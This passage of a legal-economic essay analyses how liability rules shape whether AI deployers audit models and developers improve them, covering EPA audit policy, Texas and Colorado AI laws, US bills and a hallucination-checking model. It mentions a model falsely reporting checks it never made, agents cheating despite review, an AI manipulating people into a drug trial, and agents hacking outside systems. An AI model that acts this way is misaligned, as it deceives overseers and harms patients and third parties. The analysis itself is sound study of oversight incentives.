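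Fear of exposure can also affect what a firm tells the court. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, describes a finding by the economists Chu and Qian that a firm has a strong reason to withhold what it knows about an employee's conduct when it is liable only if the employee was negligent. A clinic might likewise keep quiet about a nurse who approved the model's marks without reading the messages.

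### A high penalty with a discount

For most corporate wrongdoing, Arlen and Kraakman prefer a composite regime, which combines strict and duty-based liability. A firm that has met its duties to monitor, investigate and report still pays a substantial residual penalty, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection when a firm meets those duties. A firm that has neglected them pays a higher default penalty. The residual penalty makes the firm consider the harm when deciding how much business to do and how much to spend on prevention, while the gap between the two penalties gives it a reason to monitor.

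In the example with five employees, the residual penalty is h ÷ 1/2 = 2h. A firm that monitors expects to pay 3 × 1/2 × 2h = 3h in penalties, plus the cost of monitoring, M. A firm that does not monitor expects to pay one default penalty, so the default must be at least M + 3h. The default must also be high enough to make a firm report a wrong it has already found. If the authorities have an 80% chance of discovering that wrong themselves, a firm that stays silent expects to pay 0.8 times the default, while a firm that reports pays 2h. The default must therefore be at least 2.5h, which M + 3h already is.

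A similar rule could work for the clinic. At a tracing probability of 0.3, not auditing costs it $60,000 in ordinary damages, while auditing and paying for the remaining harm costs $120,000. More than doubling the damages for clinics that do not audit would make auditing cheaper. Multiplying the damages by about 3.3 (1 divided by 0.3) would raise the cost of not auditing to the full $200,000 of harm.

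Courts would find some of these quantities hard to estimate, especially the probability of detection. But as in an ordinary negligence case, a court only needs to ask whether the firm omitted a further measure that was worth its cost, not work out the best possible monitoring program. Arlen and Kraakman also warn against making the discount all-or-nothing, because a firm that expects to fail one duty may then abandon the others. For example, a clinic that doubts its staff will report every fault should still get part of the discount for auditing.

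The federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, which date from 1991, are the best-known composite regime in American law. They allow a fine of two to four times a base amount, which often depends on the harm, but reduce the fine if the company had an effective program to detect violations and promptly reported those it found.

High default penalties do not work against a firm that cannot pay them. If the clinic had assets of only $400,000, tripling its damages would add little to what it could lose. Arlen and Kraakman suggest that the government could instead inspect such firms' monitoring programs periodically and penalize shortcomings before anyone commits a wrong. The penalty could then be small enough for the firm to pay.

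### When the wrongdoer is a model

Much of this theory concerns people who can lose their jobs or savings. Kraakman explains that the case for holding an employer liable is strongest when the employee could not pay for the harm and the employer can monitor or control the employee's behavior. A model has no assets, and its deployer has at least some control over how it works. The economic argument therefore favors strict liability for deployers, but existing doctrine does not provide for it if, as the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded, nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system.

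Deterrence is the part of the theory that applies least well to AI models. A broker may behave honestly out of fear that someone is listening to the recordings, but the clinic cannot count on monitoring to deter its model. In Vaid's experiments, many agents cheated even after seeing a reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. Monitoring a model is useful mainly because the deployer can then repair it, restrict it or switch it off. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge in a footnote that a strictly liable firm may have a reason to police if detection also stops further wrongs. The clinic's audit does this, so it can be worth its cost even under strict liability.

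One of their arguments for duty-based liability is also weaker for the clinic. Brokers often cannot tell whether their firm listens to its recordings. Once the threat of monitoring has deterred as many brokers as it can, a strictly liable firm saves money by not listening, and brokers who realize this will ignore the threat. Under a duty-based rule the threat is believable, because the firm must listen to escape liability. The clinic does not depend on such a threat, because its audit prevents harm only if someone carries it out. The problem remains for the people who review the logs, since a nurse who believes that nobody checks her reviews may only skim the logs.

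The effect of exposure to liability is just as strong, because a log can help prove a case against the clinic whether the wrongdoer was a broker or a model.

### Environmental audits

American environmental law has included several attempts to make self-inspection less risky for firms. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that many firms cannot comply with pollution rules unless they inspect themselves. Occidental Petroleum, for example, had to monitor 140,000 points for possible leaks to comply at its Texas facilities. But in several well-publicized cases in the 1990s, firms discovered that practices they had thought harmless were causing illegal emissions, told regulators and received large fines.

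Many states responded with laws that kept environmental audit reports out of court. By August 2001, five states had such a privilege, one gave immunity to firms that reported and corrected violations, and twenty had both. Arlen and Kraakman criticize audit privileges because they prevent prosecutors from using a firm's findings against the employees responsible. This matters less when a model misbehaves rather than an employee, although a patient could lose evidence needed to sue the developer. They also argue that a privilege removes a reason not to audit without giving firms a reason to audit, and this criticism applies fully to deployers. At a tracing probability of 0.3, a strictly liable clinic whose audits were privileged would still pay $106,000 on average if it audited and $60,000 if it did not.

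The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these laws and adopted its own policy in 1995, which it revised in 2000. One part of an EPA fine takes away what the firm saved or gained by breaking the law, and the other, called the gravity component, punishes the violation. The agency waives the whole gravity component if a firm finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it within 21 days and without prompting, corrects it within 60 days and takes steps to prevent another. A firm that meets the other conditions but finds the violation in some other way can have 75% of the gravity component waived. Repeated violations and those that caused or may cause serious harm do not qualify.

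This policy resembles a composite regime because a firm that audits and reports still pays something, but the remaining payment is based on what the firm gained rather than the harm it did. The policy is also only guidance for officials, so a firm that discloses a violation has no enforceable right to the reduction.

### What firms disclosed

The EPA presented its policy as a success, announcing that about 670 organizations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities by October 1999. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared about 3,400 violations disclosed in 137 completed cases under the policy with more than 20,000 that the agency had pursued through its usual enforcement between 1994 and 1999.

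Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the violations that firms disclosed, but only 17.0% of those in ordinary enforcement. The telephone company GTE, for example, disclosed hundreds of failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. Before any reduction for disclosure, the average fine was $5,674 per violation under the policy, compared with $17,800 in the agency's ordinary administrative cases and $527,236 in court cases. A missing report can conceal a serious danger, so the type of violation alone does not show how serious it was. But the lower fines suggest that firms mostly disclosed minor violations.

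The design of the discount may be part of the reason. Suppose the gravity component is a share x of the total fine F, and the EPA would discover the violation by itself with probability p. A firm that discloses pays (1 − x)F, and a firm that keeps quiet expects to pay pF, so disclosure is cheaper only if x exceeds 1 − p. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the gravity component must be more than 90% of the fine. It often is when the violation is a missing report, because failing to file saves a firm little money. In GTE's case, the gravity component was $2.38 million, or 98% of the total. A factory that avoids buying pollution controls saves much more, and the EPA does not waive the part of the fine that recovers those savings.

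Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data could not rule out. Missing reports may be easier to find than leaks. Some firms may have disclosed trivial violations to divert attention from serious ones. Disclosing an illegal discharge could also help private plaintiffs sue, whereas a corrected reporting failure generally could not support a lawsuit. The policy also excluded violations that caused serious harm, which explains some of the difference.

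Fear of private lawsuits is the explanation most relevant to AI deployers. A regulator can waive its own fine but not the damages the clinic owes its patients. Under a policy like the EPA's, the clinic might readily disclose that it had lost a month of logs but stay silent about a fault that had injured someone.

Disclosures are also an incomplete measure of auditing. A firm that audits itself, repairs what it finds and tells nobody has done much of what the law is meant to achieve, but it does not appear in the EPA's records. Pfaff and Sanchirico argue that a policy could reward such firms without requiring disclosure. The regulator could reduce the fine when it detected a violation partly because of the firm's own audit records, to offset the greater chance of detection those records create. A similar rule could reduce a clinic's penalty when its own logs were used to prove the case against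 it.

Later research on disclosure had mixed results. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared all 551 companies that used the EPA policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had not used it and whose violations were discovered in other ways. It again found that firms used the policy mainly to disclose violations of reporting requirements, and that large companies used it more than small ones. It found no evidence that inspections and enforcement led firms to disclose more, but every company in the comparison group had already come to regulators' attention, which could hide such an effect.

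*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. Facilities were also more likely to disclose if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Short and Toffel later found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better. Both results suggest that leniency works best when a firm also has reason to fear discovery, which is what the clinic's calculation predicts.

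According to *Consequences of Environmental Self-Policing*, the EPA's only formal evaluation of the policy was a voluntary survey in 1999 of a small number of companies that had used it. Most of those companies were satisfied, but a survey of users cannot show why other firms did not use it.

### Cosmetic compliance

If the law rewards firms for having a monitoring program, some may buy one that satisfies a court but doesn't detect failures. Krawiec (2005), in *Organizational Misconduct*, argues that duty-based liability is likely to fail for this reason. Courts and regulators can see whether a firm has an ethics code, a training course or a compliance office, but they know little about whether these reduce misconduct. A firm can therefore reduce its liability by adopting cheap and ineffective measures. Its employees know the measures are for show, so the program does not deter them.

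As evidence, Krawiec cites several large studies in which organizations with more of these compliance measures also had more misconduct. The correlation does not prove that the measures are useless, since organizations with serious problems may be the most likely to adopt them. Krawiec also notes that lawyers, consultants and compliance staff profit from rules that reward such programs, which might explain why the rules spread without good evidence that they work.

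Suppose a consultant charges $5,000 for an impressive report without really reviewing the logs, and a court accepts the report as proof of reasonable care. Under negligence, the clinic would then pay $5,000 instead of $100,000, so it would be tempted to buy the report.

Residual liability makes a false audit less profitable. If the clinic had to pay for all traceable harm even after earning the discount, a false audit would cost it $5,000 + $200,000 × q, where q is the share of harm that patients can trace, and a real audit would cost $120,000. The real audit is cheaper when q exceeds about 0.58. Below that, a composite regime is also open to cosmetic compliance, so the court must be able to tell a real audit from a false one.

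Courts may find this easier with AI logs than with the programs Krawiec discusses, such as ethics codes and diversity training. An expert can check the clinic's audit against a sample of the same logs. The clinic could also test its auditors by adding invented checks to the records they review and counting how many they notice. An audit that missed most of them would be a poor defense.

Krawiec would keep strict liability but modify it. Firms could have limited privileges for their internal findings, and lower penalties if they showed afterwards that their monitoring had revealed useful information and that they had acted on it. A consultant's report with no useful findings would earn the firm nothing. But by Arlen and Kraakman's analysis, if a firm gets the full discount only when it finds a wrong before the government does, it may monitor more than is worthwhile.

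### Texas protects firms that test

Some American AI laws now include safe harbors for firms that find their own violations. One is the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026. Sivesind (2025) reports in *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* that the act applies to anyone who develops or deploys AI systems in the state. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

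The Texas act bars a finding of liability against a defendant for a violation it discovers through feedback from others, by following state agencies' guidelines, or through testing, including adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The act also protects a defendant that finds a violation through internal review if the defendant substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risk, such as the one published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

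A firm that discovers a violation is safer in Texas than under the EPA's policy, which leaves part of the fine in place. But the EPA requires firms to disclose and correct what they find, and the Texas safe harbor does not expressly require either. It is unclear whether a deployer that discovered a violation and did nothing would keep its protection. A separate provision gives firms 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. Such cure periods reduce the incentive to search, because a firm can wait for the regulator to find the problem and still avoid a penalty.

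The Texas act would give the clinic little protection. Its main prohibitions cover deliberate conduct, such as deploying a system intending to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. A clinic that unknowingly uses a faulty model has probably not violated them. The safe harbor also applies only to actions the state brings under the act, so patients could still sue the clinic for negligence and use its test results as evidence.

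### Colorado removed its duty of care

Colorado came closer to a system that places duties on deployers. Its 2024 AI act covered systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on employment, housing and health care. According to Alston & Bird, the act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from unlawful discrimination by AI systems. Deployers also had to run risk management programs, carry out impact assessments and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general.

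The Colorado act would have presumed that a deployer meeting its requirements had used reasonable care. It would also have given a deployer a defense if the deployer discovered a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, cured it, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. This defense was stricter than the Texas safe harbor because it required a cure. The duty was narrow, however, and a deployer whose model delayed urgent messages from all patients equally would not have breached it.

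None of this took effect. Colorado postponed the act from February to June 2026, and it faced a lawsuit and strong criticism from industry. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. That date had not changed when Zweifel-Keegan (2026) reviewed the law in *A view from DC* on November 20.

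Colorado's replacement for its AI Act removed most of the provisions that would have made deployers look for faults. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* lists the duty of care, risk management programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general among the deletions. Deployers must still tell people when an automated system has been used to make an important decision about them, and people who receive an adverse decision can correct inaccurate personal information. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies must also keep records for three years and can face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 they will have 60 days to cure violations.

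Reasonable care still matters in Colorado, where patients can bring ordinary negligence claims over injuries. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) expects businesses to keep using AI governance frameworks to show that they took reasonable care. It also notes that developers and deployers cannot use contracts to shift responsibility for discrimination claims.

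The duty to keep records could affect monitoring more than the legislature intended. If patients can use the required records to prove what a model did, a covered clinic can no longer reduce its exposure by keeping none. It would then do better to read them, since keeping logs without reading them was the most expensive choice in the earlier figures. But the act may require only records showing that the clinic gave the right notices, and those would not reveal that a model had invented a medication check.

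Enforcement may also depend on what a deployer knew. The attorney general's office published interim draft rules on October 6, 2026, and said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this statement does not bind the office. The Chamber wants the rules to define "knowing" and "repeated" violations as systemic or uncorrected failures, not isolated errors. The Chamber aims to limit its members' liability, but the distinction would also protect deployers that audit. Without it, a clinic that found a violation and was still correcting it could be treated more harshly than one that never looked.

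## Dividing liability between deployer and developer

The clinic can find a fault in its model, but only the developer can retrain the model. Suppose 100 clinics use the same faulty model. The developer could correct it for all of them for $2 million, while separate repairs at $200,000 per clinic would total $20 million. But the developer may not learn of the fault until a clinic compares the checks the model reported making with the files the model opened.

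Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that liability should generally fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. This principle is easy to apply when one party can prevent the accident alone, but here the clinic can find the fault most cheaply and the developer can correct it most cheaply. A rule that puts all the liability on one of them therefore weakens the other's reason to act.

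### A doctor, a fallible model and a costly check

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyzes this trade-off with an economic model. An expert chooses between a safe option and a risky one, like a doctor choosing between an established medicine and surgery. The safe option is worth 0. Surgery brings the doctor a gain, but in some patients it causes harm greater than that gain, and it may also damage the doctor's reputation.

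The doctor can buy a recommendation from an AI system. With probability ρ, the system's accuracy, the recommendation rests on sound information and is correct. Otherwise the system hallucinates, meaning it produces a plausible answer from false information, and the answer is right only half the time. A system with an accuracy of 0.6 is therefore right 80% of the time. The doctor can also pay to check a recommendation. A check exposes some hallucinations and never raises a false alarm.

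| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Gain from surgery | 1 |
| H | Harm to the patient if surgery goes wrong | 4 |
| d | Damage to the doctor's reputation if surgery goes wrong | 0 |
| q | Chance that surgery would be harmful, before any advice (not the tracing probability) | 0.5 |
| m | Chance that a check exposes a hallucination | 0.8 |
| k | Cost of a check | 0.1 |

The developer moves first. It starts from a publicly known baseline accuracy, decides privately whether to pay for improvements, and sets a price. The doctor sees the price but not the improvements, and decides whether to buy the system, whether to check its advice and how to treat the patient.

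De Chiara and his coauthors compare three liability rules. Under operator liability, the doctor, who is the deployer (they say "operator"), compensates the patient. Under developer liability, the developer pays if the doctor followed a recommendation to operate. Under conditional liability, the doctor pays unless she checked the recommendation, in which case the developer pays.

Without advice, surgery is worth 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1 on average, so the doctor prescribes the medicine. Advice against surgery only confirms that choice, which means that checking matters only when the system recommends surgery. With these figures, such a recommendation is a hallucination with probability 1 − ρ, and surgery then goes wrong half the time. Operating without a check is therefore worth

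1 − 4 × (1 − ρ)/2 = 2ρ − 1.

If the doctor checks first, she catches 80% of the hallucinations and prescribes the medicine in those cases. She operates with probability ρ + 0.2(1 − ρ) and causes harm with probability 0.1(1 − ρ), so checking first is worth

ρ + 0.2(1 − ρ) − 4 × 0.1(1 − ρ) − 0.1 = 1.2ρ − 0.3.

| Accuracy ρ | Operate without checking | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.60 | −0.06 | Prescribe the medicine |
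| 0.4 | −0.20 | 0.18 | Check |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.66 | Check |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.78 | Operate without checking |

Checking is best when accuracy is between 0.25 and 0.875. Below 0.25, surgery is too dangerous even after a check finds nothing wrong. Above 0.875, hallucinations are too rare for a check to be worth its cost. Under operator liability, the doctor pays for the harm, so she weighs the same costs and benefits as society and makes the efficient choice at every level of accuracy.

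Under developer liability, the deployer gets a payoff of 1 from every operation the system recommends and loses nothing if the operation goes wrong. A check would only cost her money, so she never makes one, however inaccurate the system is.

### Who pays for a better model?

Operator liability gives the developer no incentive to improve the system. Because the developer doesn't pay for harm, it could profit from greater accuracy only by charging more. But the doctor using the system cannot see whether the developer has improved it, and whatever price she agrees to, the developer keeps more money if it hasn't. She expects this, so she pays only for the baseline accuracy.

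This result depends on users being unable to observe the system's accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues show that if users could observe it, they would pay more for a more accurate system, and operator liability would produce efficient accuracy as well as efficient checking. Public tests therefore help, although a clinic may not learn from a general test how often the model will invent medication checks in the clinic's records.

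A liable developer has a direct reason to improve accuracy. If the doctor never checks, expected damages are 1 − ρ per recommendation, counting recommendations for and against surgery. Suppose, to simplify the paper's cost function, that the developer can raise accuracy by 0.05 at a cost of 0.02 per recommendation. Only a liable developer makes the improvement, because it saves 0.05 in damages. The table shows the combined value of each recommendation to everyone involved, net of all costs.

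| Baseline accuracy | Operator liability | Developer liability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.09 | 0 (the developer does not sell the system) |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

At a baseline accuracy of 0.4, the damages would exceed the most a doctor would pay for the system, so a liable developer would not sell it. At 0.6, the developer sells it, but the doctor's checks would be worth more than the improvement. Above 0.8, the improvement is worth more than the checks. More generally, the paper concludes that operator liability can be the better rule only if it leads to worthwhile checking, and that developer liability is always better once baseline accuracy is high enough.

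The best rule may therefore change as models improve. It may also differ by task, because the same model can sort routine messages accurately but be unreliable when reporting whether it has read every file. If a legislature moved liability to developers because models had become accurate on average, deployers could lose their reason to check models on tasks where they still fail often.

### When a better model makes things worse

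Under developer liability, an improvement in the model can also lead a doctor to stop checking too early, if her reputation matters enough for her to check even though she owes no damages. This cannot happen in the example above, where the doctor has no reputation at stake, because she checks efficiently under operator liability and never checks under developer liability.

Let S be everything the expert stands to lose if surgery goes wrong. S includes d, and also H if the expert is liable. The expert stops checking when accuracy rises above

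[m(qS − V) − k] / [m(qS − V) − k + 2(1 − q)k].

If the developer is liable and the damage to the doctor's reputation, d, is 4, then S is 4, as in the first example, and the doctor again stops checking at an accuracy of 0.875. But a failed operation now causes a total loss of 8, 4 to her and 4 to the patient. With S = 8 in the formula, checking remains worthwhile up to an accuracy of about 0.96.

If the system's accuracy rises from 0.87 to 0.88, the doctor stops checking, and the average value of a recommendation to operate falls from 0.69 to 0.52. Accuracy has to reach about 0.92 to make up the loss. The doctor calculates correctly but ignores the harm to the patient because someone else pays for it, so her decision to stop checking is not automation bias.

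The deployer can also check too much. When the system's accuracy is between 0.25 and about 0.44, she buys it and checks its advice, although society would be better off if she did not use it.

### The rule that resembles negligence

Conditional liability is the closest of the three rules to negligence, because an expert who takes the required precaution owes nothing. This rule gives the doctor a strong reason to check. In the original example, with no reputation at stake, she checks at any accuracy below about 0.92 if the court can see what her check found. This is too much checking, since a check benefits society on net only when accuracy is between 0.25 and 0.875.

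The rule works much worse if the court can see that the expert checked but not what she found. At any accuracy below 0.95, she then pays 0.1 for a check and operates regardless of the result, because the developer will pay for the harm. This is the kind of cosmetic compliance Krawiec describes. A court applying this rule would therefore have to verify both that the expert checked and that she acted on the result. A clinic's logs might show that a nurse opened a flagged message, but not whether she noticed an invented medication check and ignored it.

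Conditional liability also gives the developer less reason to improve the system. When the doctor checks, she catches four-fifths of the hallucinations, so the 0.05 improvement saves the developer only 0.01 in damages. The developer will not spend 0.02 on the improvement, although it would be worth 0.03 to all parties combined. If the system is accurate enough for the doctor to stop checking, the developer escapes liability. De Chiara and colleagues find for similar reasons that better human checking can lead a developer to choose inefficiently low accuracy.

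A court applying the Hand formula could do better than the paper's conditional rule. It would find the doctor negligent for skipping a check only if the check was worth its cost. If the developer were strictly liable whenever the doctor had taken reasonable care, then with the figures above, the doctor would check when the system's accuracy was between 0.25 and 0.875. Above 0.875, checks would no longer be worthwhile, so the doctor would stop checking and the developer would pay for the remaining harm, which would give it a reason to reduce that harm. But the court would need to know the system's accuracy, which even the doctor cannot observe. The developer's test results would often be the best evidence.

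Splitting the damages is simpler, but a split can remove the incentive to check. If the doctor pays half, she stands to lose 2, and a check is never worth 0.1 to her. With these figures, she won't check at any level of accuracy unless she bears at least 57% of the damages. If she bears 75%, she stops checking once accuracy reaches 0.75 instead of 0.875.

The same problem arises when a court divides damages by fault, as courts in many American states do. At a tracing probability of 0.7, not auditing costs the clinic $140,000 on average, more than the $100,000 cost of auditing. If a court assigned half the fault to the developer, not auditing would cost the clinic $70,000 on average, less than auditing.

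The paper's results do not apply exactly to the clinic. In the paper, the doctor checks one recommendation at a time, and her check does not improve the system. The clinic's audit can lead to a repair that protects later patients, so monitoring is more valuable there than in the paper. The paper also assumes that every injured patient recovers full compensation and that both parties can afford to pay.

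### What legal scholars propose

Herbosch's *Liability for AI Agents* (2025) argues that people who did not choose to deal with an AI system should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer. A patient who doesn't know that a clinic uses AI cannot take precautions against it, so making the patient bear the loss would not prevent harm. Herbosch would divide liability between the developer and the deployer so that each has a reason to take care.

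Herbosch would make a deployer's duty of care depend on the complexity of the system, its field of use and what the developer had told the deployer about it, rather than hold deployers strictly liable. The better a deployer could judge the system, the more responsibility it would bear, and in simple cases with full information its liability might be close to strict. Developers would gain from explaining a system's limits, because doing so would move some responsibility to the deployer.

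This addresses the secrecy that makes operator liability fail in De Chiara's model, but a developer could then list every imaginable failure in its documentation and blame the clinic for any of them. Courts would therefore have to give much more weight to specific warnings. A clinic learns almost nothing about whether to audit from a warning that a model "may make mistakes", but it learns what to look for if the warning is that the model reported checks that never happened in 1% of tests. Courts would also have to treat a clinic as having read the documentation even if it hadn't, because otherwise it could reduce its duty by not reading.

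Herbosch adds that AI use can benefit people who pay nothing for it, such as future patients who get better treatment. Making companies pay for all the harm when they receive only part of the benefit could discourage useful systems. Herbosch therefore suggests that insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover some of the loss. If these paid out whether or not the clinic had audited, they would weaken its incentive to audit, as a fixed-premium policy does.

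In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil puts more of the burden on developers and compares building the most advanced AI systems to blasting with dynamite. Developers would be strictly liable even if they had followed best practices, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. This reasoning applies most clearly to faults that no deployer could find. If a deployer could easily find a fault, making only the developer pay would give the deployer little reason to look for it.

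Weil also wants punitive damages for near misses, in which a system causes a modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. In one of his examples, an AI system running a drug trial cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Neither the developer nor the drug company wanted this. Such damages would give a developer a strong reason to look for similar behavior in its own tests. They could also make the developer reluctant to receive reports from deployers, since a report would help prove it had known of the danger.

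Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would likewise strengthen the claim against the developer, but the patient could still sue the clinic for failing to audit. If courts allowed both claims, the result would be close to developer liability combined with a negligence standard for the deployer.

### Bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senators Durbin and Hawley, would make developers liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express promises, and strictly liable for defective and unreasonably dangerous products. Courts could infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, much as Ramakrishnan proposes, and people could claim for financial losses as well as injuries.

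Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, provided that the developer was a party and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, the deployer would be liable in its place and could seek reimbursement from the developer.

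A clinic that used its model as intended and never audited it would therefore usually owe nothing under this bill. Patients could probably still sue the clinic for negligence under state law, because the bill overrides state law only where they conflict. The substitution rule gives the clinic a reason to buy from a financially sound developer but little additional reason to read the model's logs.

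Another U.S. Senate bill, the RISE Act of 2025, would move liability in the opposite direction. It would protect qualifying developers from state-law claims over errors that arise when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, uses an AI product to provide professional services. The protection would not cover fraud or knowing misrepresentation. This resembles what De Chiara calls operator liability, so doctors would have good reason to check the product's output. To qualify, developers would have to publish information about their models. If that information let doctors judge a model's accuracy, it could restore some of the developer's incentive to improve it.

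A third approach puts duties on both parties. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), a discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The clinic would still have a reason to audit, as long as the developer's share of the damages was not too large.

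Lawmakers made several more proposals in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems. In September, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that senators were debating whether to let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senators Hawley and Murphy then introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The clinic's fault involves no hacking, so this bill would not affect it. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act concentrates on developers and would make it easier for third parties to sue them (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

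The White House also favors liability, but through lawsuits instead of new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt whether existing US law covers agents that act against their instructions. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his own party and the White House. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

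### How contracts move the cost

A contract between a clinic and a developer can determine which of them finally bears the cost of liability, but it normally cannot remove a patient's right to sue. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can bargain freely and without cost will reach an efficient arrangement however the law first assigns liability. Herbosch doubts that this holds for AI, partly because deployers of unpredictable systems lack the information they need to bargain well. Patients also take no part in the bargaining.

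An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability. A liability cap limits how much one party can recover from the other. To see how they affect monitoring, suppose the clinic's tracing probability is 0.7, a clinic that audits has taken reasonable care, and the clinic pays the developer $50,000 a year. Without an audit, a faulty model leads to $700,000 in damages. The patients collect all of it from the clinic, which then seeks the developer's share.

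| Terms between the clinic and the developer | Average cost without an audit | Average cost with an audit and any repair |
|---|---|---|
| Each bears half the damages | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Each bears half, but the developer's share is capped at a year's fees | $130,000 | $100,000 |
| The developer indemnifies the clinic in full | $0 | $100,000 |
| The developer indemnifies the clinic and repairs the model, but only if the clinic audits it and reports faults | $140,000 | $60,000 |

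The cap on the developer's liability makes auditing worthwhile for the clinic, because the clinic bears most of the damages. It also leaves the developer with little to lose from a faulty model, so its effect is close to that of operator liability. A full indemnity shifts the damages to the developer and leaves the clinic with little reason to audit. The conditional indemnity gives the clinic the strongest reason to audit and still makes the developer pay for the repair.

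Actual contracts have mostly resembled the second row. In 2025, the standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic limited liability, with some exceptions, to the fees the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. They also made customers responsible for checking outputs for accuracy. Both companies promised to defend paying customers against certain intellectual-property claims, but not against claims by injured patients. A clinic on these terms could recover little from the developer after an accident.

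Copyright indemnities show that developers will sometimes accept more liability. Microsoft announced in 2023 that it would protect paying customers from copyright claims over its AI products' output if they used its built-in safeguards. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage adoption and commit the developer to avoiding infringement. Customers cannot see how much care the developer takes, but they know it will lose money if it takes too little. An indemnity for injuries could work the same way, with regular audits as the condition.

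Some existing and proposed laws restrict these bargains. The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would prohibit a developer's contract with a deployer from unreasonably limiting liability, and courts would not enforce such a term. In the table, removing the cap would give the developer more reason to improve the model but would reduce the clinic's cost of not auditing from $130,000 to $70,000. European product liability law likewise prevents a developer from escaping liability to injured people by contract.

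Contracts and product design also determine what a deployer can monitor. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it did not show customers the models' full reasoning. Such restrictions may protect trade secrets, but they can make checks less effective. If the doctor in the original example could catch only 40% of hallucinations instead of 80%, checking would be worthwhile only when accuracy is between about 0.44 and 0.75. A clinic negotiating a contract therefore has reason to ask for records of the files the model opened and the tools it used, and for the right to keep those records long enough to audit them.

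Contract terms about reporting faults to the developer matter because a clinic that finds a fault receives only a small part of the benefit. If all 100 clinics in the earlier example paid for separate $60,000 audits, they would spend $6 million. If the same fault affected every clinic, one good audit could reveal it to all of them, but each clinic would prefer that another paid. The developer could solve this by giving one clinic a $60,000 discount to cover an audit and spreading the cost across all 100, at $600 each. The other clinics would still need some checks of their own, because the model may behave differently with their records.

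The contract would also need to specify what happens after a deployer reports a fault. EU law will require some deployers to tell the developer about certain risks, but a clinic gains little from reporting a fault if the developer may ignore it. A useful term would set a deadline for the developer to investigate and require it to warn its other customers. If a confidentiality clause prevented such warnings, the other 99 clinics would have only their original suspicion of a 20% chance of a fault. At that level of suspicion, a clinic would still profit from staying ignorant if courts consider only what it actually knew.

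## GDPR fines for failing to detect security failures

Data protection law shows how a duty to monitor works in practice. Since May 2018 the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required organizations to keep personal data secure, and regulators have fined some of them for failing to notice security failures. The duty falls mainly on the controller, the organization that decides why and how personal data are processed. Controllers often depend on software and contractors they cannot fully inspect, much as the clinic depends on a model that someone else built. Like a faulty model, an intruder in a network can do harm for months while everything seems to work. The comparison fits detection better than prevention, because a deployer cannot retrain its model the way a controller can usually fix its own network.

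### Appropriate security and reasonable care

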